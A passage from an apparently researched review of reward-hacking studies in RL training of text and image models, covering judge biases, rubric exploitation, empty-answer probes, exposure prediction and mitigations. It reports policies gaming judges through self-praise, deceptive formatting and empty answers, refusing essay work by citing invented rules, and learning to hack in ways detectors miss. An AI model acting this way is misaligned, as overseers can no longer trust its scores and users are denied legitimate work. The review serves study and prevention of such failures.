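The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers with its odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio is about 0.54. Within each task, a lower ratio went with hacking that started later. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy produces it often enough to encounter the bonus. Six runs are few, and the order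 isn't perfect across the two tasks, but the explanation agrees with the theory that a behavior grows in proportion to how often the policy already shows it. They offer a similar explanation for the two runs without hacking. Warm phrases are rare in answers to formal instructions, so the policy may have needed more time.

Once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every case except the layout bias. When asked outright to use that layout, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. With health questions and favored words, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at 91 with 0.5 and at 70 with 1.0.

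The damage depended on which bias was planted. On a separate instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. On health questions, the self-praise policy again scored below the original model, at 36.1 compared with 42.8. The policies that learned favored words or warm phrases scored slightly above the original model, at 44.4 and 43.2. They improved despite hacking their judge, but by less than the policy trained without a planted bias, which scored 47.4.

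The self-praising policy from the instruction-following task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, above both the original model (10.3) and the cleanly trained one (8.5), so the problem didn't show up in this benchmark.

### Finding the moment when hacking starts

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which two measures were both above their thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers have the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The choice of thresholds made little difference for most runs, but for the layout bias the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

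A developer with an ordinary judge can't compute that gap. The researchers therefore built a detector that uses only the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores a developer would have. The detector, a language model with analysis tools, compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and then narrows down when the change began. Over the six runs with hacking, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same files were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three samples at each of 16 fixed points, missed the hacking in three runs.

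These tests included only runs with hacking, so they don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The planted biases are also easier to describe than most real ones, and each run had only one.

The clean score is also an imperfect measure of quality. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both the clean score and the bonus, and its biases count as quality in the experiment. Two of the researchers checked a sample of clean scores and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reassuring on the whole, but they don't report whether the error grew as the policies changed.

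### Rubrics with no planted bias

Policies also find flaws in rubric-based rewards that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b checking the rubrics. Instead of one gold standard they used a panel of three: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated

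exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / all newly credited criteria

with each criterion counted by its weight. On medical questions, the rate rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. With gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge therefore helped a great deal, but some of what the policy learned from it was still wrong. This is the same model that served as the gold standard for Liu and colleagues.

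GPT-4o-mini made mistakes about seven times as often as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

The rubrics caused a separate problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained on the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. This looks much like the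 shift of effort that Wang and Huang's theorem predicts when a score leaves qualities out.

### When the gold standard is fooled

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. The gold-standard score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, since one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

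They add that this reasoning fails if the gold standard's errors change as the policy changes. This happened with gpt-oss-120b, which presumably judged ordinary answers well, but its errors grew once the policy had learned to invent rules, and both curves rose together. A widening gap between the curves is good evidence of reward hacking, but when they rise together, the policy may be either improving or fooling both judges.

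Liu and colleagues' evidence of collapse with non-reasoning judges is fairly solid, because those policies received low gold-standard scores. Their evidence of success with reasoning judges is much weaker, at least for the Llama policy, whose high scores came from refusing to do the work. For a user, a policy that refuses every essay request may be worse than one with a low gold-standard score.

A panel of judges is harder to fool than a single judge, but the refusal strategy fooled OpenAI models from two generations. People discovered it by reading the outputs. Counting refusals on harmless requests would probably have revealed it too.

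*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used problems about rules that permit or forbid a request. A program can determine exactly which reasoning is correct on these problems, so the gold standard can't be fooled. Policies hacked the judges that were too lenient, while judges that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The judges' overall accuracy didn't predict which of these would happen. The results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of problems, but they show that lenient scoring is linked to hacking even when the gold standard makes no mistakes.

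### What may change with images

Part of this evidence should apply to policies that answer questions about images, because their answers are still text. A policy's output can include praise for its own answer whatever the question is about, and this did happen in Zhou and colleagues' multimodal run. The judge can use the image to check only claims about the image. For example, it can use a photograph of a yellow jacket to refute "a red vest", but not to refute an invented rule against describing people.

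The gold standard is also less trustworthy with images. In the text experiments, both judges read the words that the policy wrote, but when a task includes a photograph, they also have to interpret the photograph and may misread the same details. A policy that exploits such a detail would raise both scores, so the two curves would not separate.

It is also uncertain whether imitating a stronger judge's reasoning would help as much, since a small judge might learn to write convincing descriptions without learning to examine the visual input.

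The timing could differ most for image generators. A text policy has to produce self-praise by chance before training can reinforce it, which took more than 450 steps in Wang and colleagues' runs. Every image has some level of brightness and color saturation, so a judge's preference for either can affect training from the first step. That may be why oversaturation appeared much earlier in Pref-GRPO's comparison run, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare their timing directly.

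## Training runs on image tasks with flawed rewards

Several teams have studied reward hacking on image tasks, some with policies that answer questions about images and others with policies that generate them. Most of the rewards are fixed rules or scalar models, so the results are better evidence about flawed rewards in general than about reasoning judges.

### Three rewards for questions about images

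In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They first trained each model on about 2,400 worked examples, then used GRPO to train it on 649 more questions, 36% of them risky.

The outcome-only reward depends on the question's risk label and on whether the output contains a standard refusal phrase. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless question, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. Small adjustments discourage length and repetition, but the content of the answer doesn't otherwise affect the reward. If the question is about the color of a kayaker's jacket, "yellow", "red" and a remark about the weather all earn about the same.

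These points also encourage refusal. The policy isn't given the risk label, so it has to guess. If a question has probability p of being risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing earns more whenever p is above 1/3. Since 36% of the training questions are risky, a policy that couldn't tell which ones were risky would earn slightly more by refusing every question than by answering every question.

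The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds points for sharing words with a reference answer:

overlap points = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the output)

Suppose the reference is "The kayaker is wearing a yellow jacket". The output "The kayaker is wearing a red jacket" contains six of the seven words and earns 2.78 points instead of 3. The reward now penalizes needless refusals heavily but misreading the image very little.

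The evidence-aware reward adds points for mentioning items on a list of the image's contents. Another model wrote these lists in advance, and they average 19 items each. The reward deducts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. The policy would now lose points for saying "red", unless the word was on the list for another reason, such as a red kayak. All three rewards are rule-based, and no judge scored the policy's outputs during these safety runs.

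### Hacking rates from 2 to 32 billion parameters

To evaluate the policies, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family. It saw the image, question, risk label, reference answer and output, and labeled each output as hacking or not. They define

reward hacking rate = outputs labeled as hacking / all outputs

newly rewarded failure rate = the same share, counting only outputs that earned a higher training reward than the starting model's output for the same question

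The evaluator is instructed to count needless refusals, generic answers and excessive caution as hacking. The first measure includes evasive answers that the reward did not favor, so it is closer to a rate of evasive answers than a rate of hacking. The table gives this rate, in percent, on 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky questions.

| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | Evidence-aware reward |
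|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the answer-aware reward. But the evaluator also scored each output from 0 to 10 alongside the starting model's output. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's outputs scored lower than the starting model's. At least two-thirds of those did not count as hacking, so the hacking rate leaves out most of the decline.

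The 54.9% figure also needs some caution because it includes tiny drops. If ties were rare, two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons. The average change, −0.98 points at 2B and −0.64 at 32B, is clearer evidence of harm. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by 0.01 to 0.48 points across all sizes, although 26.4% of the 32B model's outputs still got worse.

In several runs, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The comparison shows that hacking was more common among outputs whose reward had risen, but it doesn't show that the failures were new. For example, if the starting model gives a long refusal and the trained model gives a short one, the short refusal earns more because of the length penalty, so it counts as a newly rewarded failure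 even though both models refused.

Adding borderline questions raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model with the outcome-only reward. Part of this increase follows from the reward itself, which gives 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference responses answer such questions with a brief safety note.

### Keywords against a judge

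The evidence-aware reward was meant to improve on the answer-aware one, but hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with it at every size. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction. Yao and colleagues suggest that policies earned the extra reward by naming objects without using them in the answer.

On questions about charts, researchers replaced a word list with a judge that looked at the image and rated how well it supported the output. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They concluded that rewarding visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable.

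This is plausible, but the contrast is weak evidence for it. The researchers used the word list on safety questions and the judge on charts, so the task changed along with the check. A fair test would apply both checks to the same questions. The researchers also don't report how often either check was right.

The judge and the evaluator were both Qwen3-VL-235B, so this result has the same weakness as Tournament-GRPO's. The safety runs were the only ones trained without the evaluator, although an appendix states that it never took part in training.

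The paper also leaves unclear what "hacking" means for a chart. The published instructions for the evaluator mention refusals and risk labels, and the paper describes no separate scoring method for charts. It also doesn't give the number of chart questions, but if there were 320, as in the safety test, the 1.5-point drop would be about five outputs.

### Which algorithm hacks fastest

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and negative scores to most other outputs, whatever the image showed. They compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that clips updates differently. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2B parameters to 45.5% at 8B.

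They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO was also the slowest of the three algorithms to reach a high reward at 2B, so it may simply have learned less from the flawed reward by the time training stopped. If so, it may also learn slowly from a good reward.

### Answers that stop depending on a video

Even a correct check on the final answer can change how a policy uses visual input. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos, and shuffled the frames of test videos to see whether the model's answers changed. At first, about 75% of answers stayed the same. Between steps 16 and 24, that share jumped to about 91%, and a second run gave almost the same curve.

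Xu takes this to mean that the policy stopped using the video. But an answer can also stay the same after shuffling if the question doesn't depend on the order of events. The policy also still answered 82% of the test questions correctly.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that did not change after shuffling. The penalty worked better when it began before the jump, where the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%. When it began after the jump, the share stayed between 78% and 88%. But accuracy was only 61% when the penalty was applied from the start of training.

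The size of the penalty may explain the loss. A correct answer in the right format normally earns 1 point, but the penalty reduces this to 0 if the answer stays the same when the frames are shuffled. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The policy can therefore earn more for a wrong answer than for a correct one on questions that don't depend on frame order.

### How image rewards fail

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of reward by training two sizes of Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images. HPS is a scalar model of human preferences that favors attractive pictures. Grounding DINO is an object detector, used here to check that the requested objects are present. ORM is a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

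Training on HPS produced oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All three rewards also allowed malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, since each penalized some of what the other missed. But the images still had overly strong colors and malformed objects. A detector can recognize a tennis racket even if its frame is bent, and HPS may give the picture a high score for its colors, so adding the two scores doesn't penalize the bent frame.

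To measure this gap, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible flaws. HPS gave the clean image a higher score in 53% of pairs, which is about chance. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time with the detector and 74% with ORM.

### What ArtifactReward changes

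The researchers' remedy is ArtifactReward. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal model, whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws. The score is the probability of "No", computed the same way as AlphaGRPO's probability of "Yes".

The procedure used about 200 labeled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. A language model examined the images that the model misjudged with the current wording and proposed new versions, and the procedure kept the ones that worked best.

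ArtifactReward scored 80% on the 202 pairs, with only two ties. Its main advantage over the detector and ORM is that it usually gives the two images in a pair different scores. The 80% would be too high if any of the images used to tune the question also appeared in the test pairs.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter policy on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades, with scores rescaled to 0–100.

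| Reward used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 | – | – |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| Object detector | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| ORM | 44.2 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| HPS and detector | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

HPS shows the clearest hacking, raising the aesthetics score but lowering the other two. ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, by 5.6 to 18.6 points, but usually lowered aesthetics. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated color.

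The evidence against the original rewards is weaker than the sample pictures suggest. Training with HPS and the detector together improved all three scores, and with the 1-billion-parameter policy, every reward improved all three, including realism. Either the damage was limited or GPT-4o missed much of it, as other judges have missed false details in images.

Other reward models lead to different flaws. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes policies that added people nobody asked for and drifted toward an anime style. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares a reward model built from an image generator with HPSv3, a newer version of HPS. Visible flaws appeared around step 1,020 with both. HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while the generator-based model led to muted colors and stray faces.

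### Written criteria against a preference score

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the single preference score with up to 20 written rules. They illustrate the problem of relying on a single score with a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the policy added a person to the picture and still received a high score.

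AutoRubric-T2I learns its rules from only 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image over the other and turns the explanations into candidate rules. A judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives the probability that each image satisfies each rule. The reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities.

Logistic regression fits the rules' weights to the human preferences, with a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. Gemini then generates new rules from the pairs that the existing rules still rank wrongly, for ten rounds.

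On the image-generation part of MMRB2, the rules raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 26.5% to 62.5%. Most of that increase comes from breaking ties. Qwen3-VL-8B would score 58.0% without the rules if each tie counted as half a correct answer. HPSv3 scored 59.4% on the same test. On HPSv3's own test data, it scored 74.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B with the rules scored 63.9%.

The next table shows the team's results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with each reward. AutoRule is an earlier method that gives all its rules equal weight.

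| Reward used in training | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training with HPSv3 made the policy worse on UniGenBench++, while training with either set of rules improved it. AutoRule provides most of the gain over HPSv3 in three of the four columns, so having written rules seems to matter more than learning their weights. The judge's base model is newer than the one behind HPSv3, which may account for some of the difference. Preference training itself may also contribute, since *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that it erodes a reward model's visual reasoning.

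Thirty annotators also judged the results. Each chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and they picked AutoRubric-T2I's picture 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error of about 4 points is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that 600 votes on 20 prompts are independent.

The learned rules can inherit the bias they are supposed to replace. In one set learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. A rule about following specific descriptions, such as colors and clothing, has a weight of 0.78. Suppose a picture of the kayaker in a yellow jacket scores 0.9 for description and 0.5 for lighting, and a better-lit picture with a red jacket scores 0.3 and 0.9. On these two rules alone, the picture with the red jacket wins by 1.60 to 1.46. Another rule in the set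 explicitly puts atmosphere ahead of details such as object counts when one picture looks much better.

Written rules at least let a developer find this bias and delete the rule that causes it. But this approach requires 20 judge calls per image and, by the team's estimate, about 20 times as much computation as a scalar model built on a multimodal model.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added rules to a preference score in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. To produce the score, they trained a scalar model on about 5 million user votes from Arena, where people compare images from anonymous models. When they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on this score alone, the reward kept rising while image quality leveled off and then fell.

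The combined reward adds checklists of what the prompt requires and rules out, along with detectors for known exploits, which work as vetoes. If a picture's preference score is 1.2 above average and a detector finds an exploit, the score drops to 0. A below-average score stays as it is. Passing the detectors adds nothing to the score, so the policy can't increase its reward by learning to satisfy them.

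In blind human votes on Arena, the trained FLUX.2-dev rated 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram-4, gained 20 points, but this result is less certain because the margin of error is 13 points. The leaderboard results include no version trained on the preference score alone, so they don't isolate the effect of the rules.

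### A reward model that keeps changing

All of these rewards stay fixed while the policy trains, which gives the policy time to find their mistakes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the reward model during training instead. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore, a scalar preference model, and a collection of good reference images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. If the policy's images score higher on average than the references, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the reward model with

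loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

where R is the reward model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reference scores 0.6 and a generated image 0.7, the loss is 1.71. Changing the scores to 0.8 and 0.3 lowers it to 0.58. Retraining thus removes the advantage that the policy had gained, and the policy has to find another way to improve.

Stable Diffusion 3 reached a PickScore of 22.78 when trained with Adv-GRPO, close to the 22.82 it reached with a fixed reward model. Human evaluators preferred the quality of the Adv-GRPO images 70% of the time, so two policies with nearly equal rewards can produce images of quite different quality. But some of PickScore's bias remained, and training still tended to reduce image quality below the original generator's.

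Another run used a reward model with no preference training. The model consists of DINOv2, a general model of visual features, and a small added layer that learns to tell reference images from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's images to the original generator's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and the policy's GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

Both versions depend on the reference images. The policy learns to resemble Qwen-Image's output, including any flaws, and nothing leads the reward model to favor pictures better than the references. The trigger is also imperfect. Mao and colleagues note that existing reward models give many good reference images low scores, so a policy could outscore them through real improvement. It could also exploit a flaw in the reward while its average score is still below theirs.

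### Hacked answers and hacked pictures

A program can count refusals in a policy's answers, but invented details may be much harder to find. In one of Yao and colleagues' chart examples, the policy gave the correct answer but supported it with evidence that wasn't in the chart. An evaluator that checked only the final answer would give this response full marks. It would have to compare each claim with the chart to find the invented evidence.

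Flaws are often easier to see in generated pictures. A person can spot a third arm without reading the prompt, but HPS did no better than chance at penalizing such errors. Simple software can track a gradual rise in brightness or saturation during training, but recognizing a deformed hand or an unrequested person takes another vision model, which can also make mistakes.

Reward hacking doesn't always appear sooner in image tasks than in video tasks. Xu's video policy changed its behavior by step 24, well before oversaturation appeared in Pref-GRPO's comparison run, though steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable. This fits the theory that common behaviors spread faster, since about three-quarters of the policy's answers already survived shuffling before the change.

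## Experiments in predicting and preventing reward hacking

Developers usually discover which flaw a policy exploits only after a training run has gone wrong. They can look for flaws earlier by giving a judge bad answers and seeing which ones it accepts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried answers with almost no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, with no reasoning after it. Judges often marked these as correct, even though they had been given the right answer for comparison.

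### Judges that accept empty answers

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often judges accept such answers to 471 mathematics problems. They also measured the accuracy of most of the judges on 1,000 ordinary answers, half right and half wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts a lone punctuation mark | Accepts an empty opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
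| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicts these failures. Larger models aren't reliably safer either, since the largest in the table accepts a punctuation mark more often than any other model. The smallest, xVerify, almost never fails. It gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, but its developers also trained it specifically to check answers, so we can't tell from the table which of the two helps.

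As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge with cut-off, empty responses as extra examples of wrong answers, which made it robust to this kind of input. Such retraining covers only the flaws that somebody has thought to include. A method called REFORM is meant to find more of them by using the reward model itself to search for its errors.

Probing a judge also doesn't reveal which flaw a policy will find. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules and judges as checkers of mathematics answers. Lyu and colleagues report that in this comparison the judges recognized more of the correct answers than the rules did, but accepted empty answers. One judge in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, failed many probes, yet no policy exploited it in training. A policy did exploit R1-Distill-Verifier, a more accurate judge built from the same model.

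### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues start from a simple idea. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Exposure is the number of outputs per training step expected to earn a reward for a given pattern. In one run, the policy produced 256 outputs per step and had two patterns it could exploit. In 2.13% of its outputs, the starting policy claimed expertise instead of solving the problem, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. In another 0.59%, the policy gave an empty justification, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The judge accepted the empty justification more often, but the policy exploited the claim of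 expertise first, at step 60.

Testing the idea more widely required policies that produce such patterns. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained any of the study's 14 known patterns. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that each pattern was rare in one version and common in another, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

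The researchers then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, tracked which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it and gave wrong answers that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points on two checks in a row.

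This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The researchers later added six runs with only two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components made different predictions. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first.

| Prediction based on | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
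| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 4 |

The six later runs are better evidence than the 12 main runs because each started from its own policy, while the main runs shared three, and because the researchers recorded their predictions before training began.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure. For the run with an exposure of 3.3, the fitted formula predicts step 82, with a range from 44 to 153. In all six later runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

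The false-positive rate predicts which patterns a policy will exploit at all nearly as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. The figure for the judge's overall accuracy was only 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A developer who can only probe the judge would therefore still learn a good deal from its false-positive rate about which patterns a policy will exploit.

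### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The starting policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on the hard set, even though some patterns had high exposure on the easy set.

GRPO's scaling offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group, each accepted output gets

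advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This version of the formula divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation. When an exploit is the only accepted output in its group, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. When the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage drops to 0.54. In the actual runs with vulnerable judges, the average advantages were 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

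An exploit doesn't fool the judge every time, though, and each failure gets a negative advantage. On average, the effect of producing the pattern is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For example, the judge accepted the claim of expertise 61% of the time. The result is +0.98 if the judge accepts 21% of all outputs, as on the hard problems, and −0.06 if it accepts 64%. Training on easy problems would slightly discourage the pattern, because honest attempts succeed more often on them.

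A judge's flaw matters most where the policy has few other ways to earn a reward. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do, would shrink the advantages on both sets but leave those on hard problems about twice as large as those on easier ones. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Fixing one flaw at a time

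Lyu and colleagues also tried to prevent exploitation by repeating four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. Exploitation then began later, by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the second, with a different pattern. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure predicted the result in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

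A later exploit may replace the first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second overtook the first before training ended. Once most samples in a group contain the first pattern, the judge's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's false-positive rate, so only a pattern with a higher false-positive rate can become more common. Exposure doesn't predict this change because it describes only the starting policy.

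The evidence comes from one small text model solving mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and from patterns that the researchers planted. When they planted none, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The method also requires a list of known patterns, and nobody auditing Liu and colleagues' judges this way would have thought to list a refusal that cites an invented rule.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a researcher's account, describes exploitation that nobody planted. The team was training several text models to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the judged accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, jumped from about 5% to about 95% on a separate test. Only 6.7% of the responses GPT-4o marked correct contained the right answer. Qwen3-4B had learned a style of formatting that led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers. The other models, including the larger Qwen3-8B,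 did not do this, which fits Lyu and colleagues' view that the risk depends on the policy as well as the judge.

### Gradient regularization

Other researchers try to prevent hacking without knowing the flaw in advance. They usually penalize the policy for drifting from the original model, but this penalty also limits what the policy can learn, and it did not stop the collapses in Liu and colleagues' runs. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose a different penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that hacked rewards tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output causes a large change in the score, while the score for a real improvement in quality should be less sensitive to small changes.

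The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. Their method therefore maximizes

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the effect of this penalty exactly would be expensive. The researchers instead calculate the gradient, take a small trial step along it, calculate the gradient again and use the difference.

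They also prove a link between sharp peaks and wrong scores. Suppose two captions of the kayaker differ only in layout, so that their true quality differs by at most 0.1, but a reward model's scores for them differ by more than 2. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss must then exceed that of perfect scores by at least

2 × (σ(2) − σ(0.1))² × share of such pairs

which is about 0.025 if one pair in ten is like this. Steering the policy away from such pairs removes that source of error.

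The experiment with a judge trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. Under ordinary training, the gradient grew suddenly, the policy began hacking the judge, and its true score collapsed. With the gradient penalty, the true score didn't collapse and ended up higher. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method also beat the usual drift penalty in training on human preferences, although a GPT model judged those results.

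The proof assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text doesn't, and that the true reward never changes abruptly, whereas in mathematics a single wrong digit can ruin an answer. The researchers also don't claim that the method prevents a policy from settling in a region where the reward is flat but wrong. Some biases in multimodal judges may be of this kind. If a judge gives slightly more credit for every extra detail or small increase in saturation, there is no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

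### GRAFT

Developers who can detect some reward hacking often penalize it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this taught the policy to hack in ways the detector missed. The researchers' alternative, GRAFT, lets the policy learn the detected hacks, but in a part of the model that they later delete.

They add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget", to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Training then works as follows:

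1. The policy writes its outputs with both sets switched on, and a detector, which the paper calls a monitor, flags the hacks it recognizes.
2. Flagged outputs keep their full reward, but they update only the forget set, at double strength.
3. Unflagged outputs update both sets.
4. The model also practices with only the retain set switched on, usually on a separate task that offers no way to hack.
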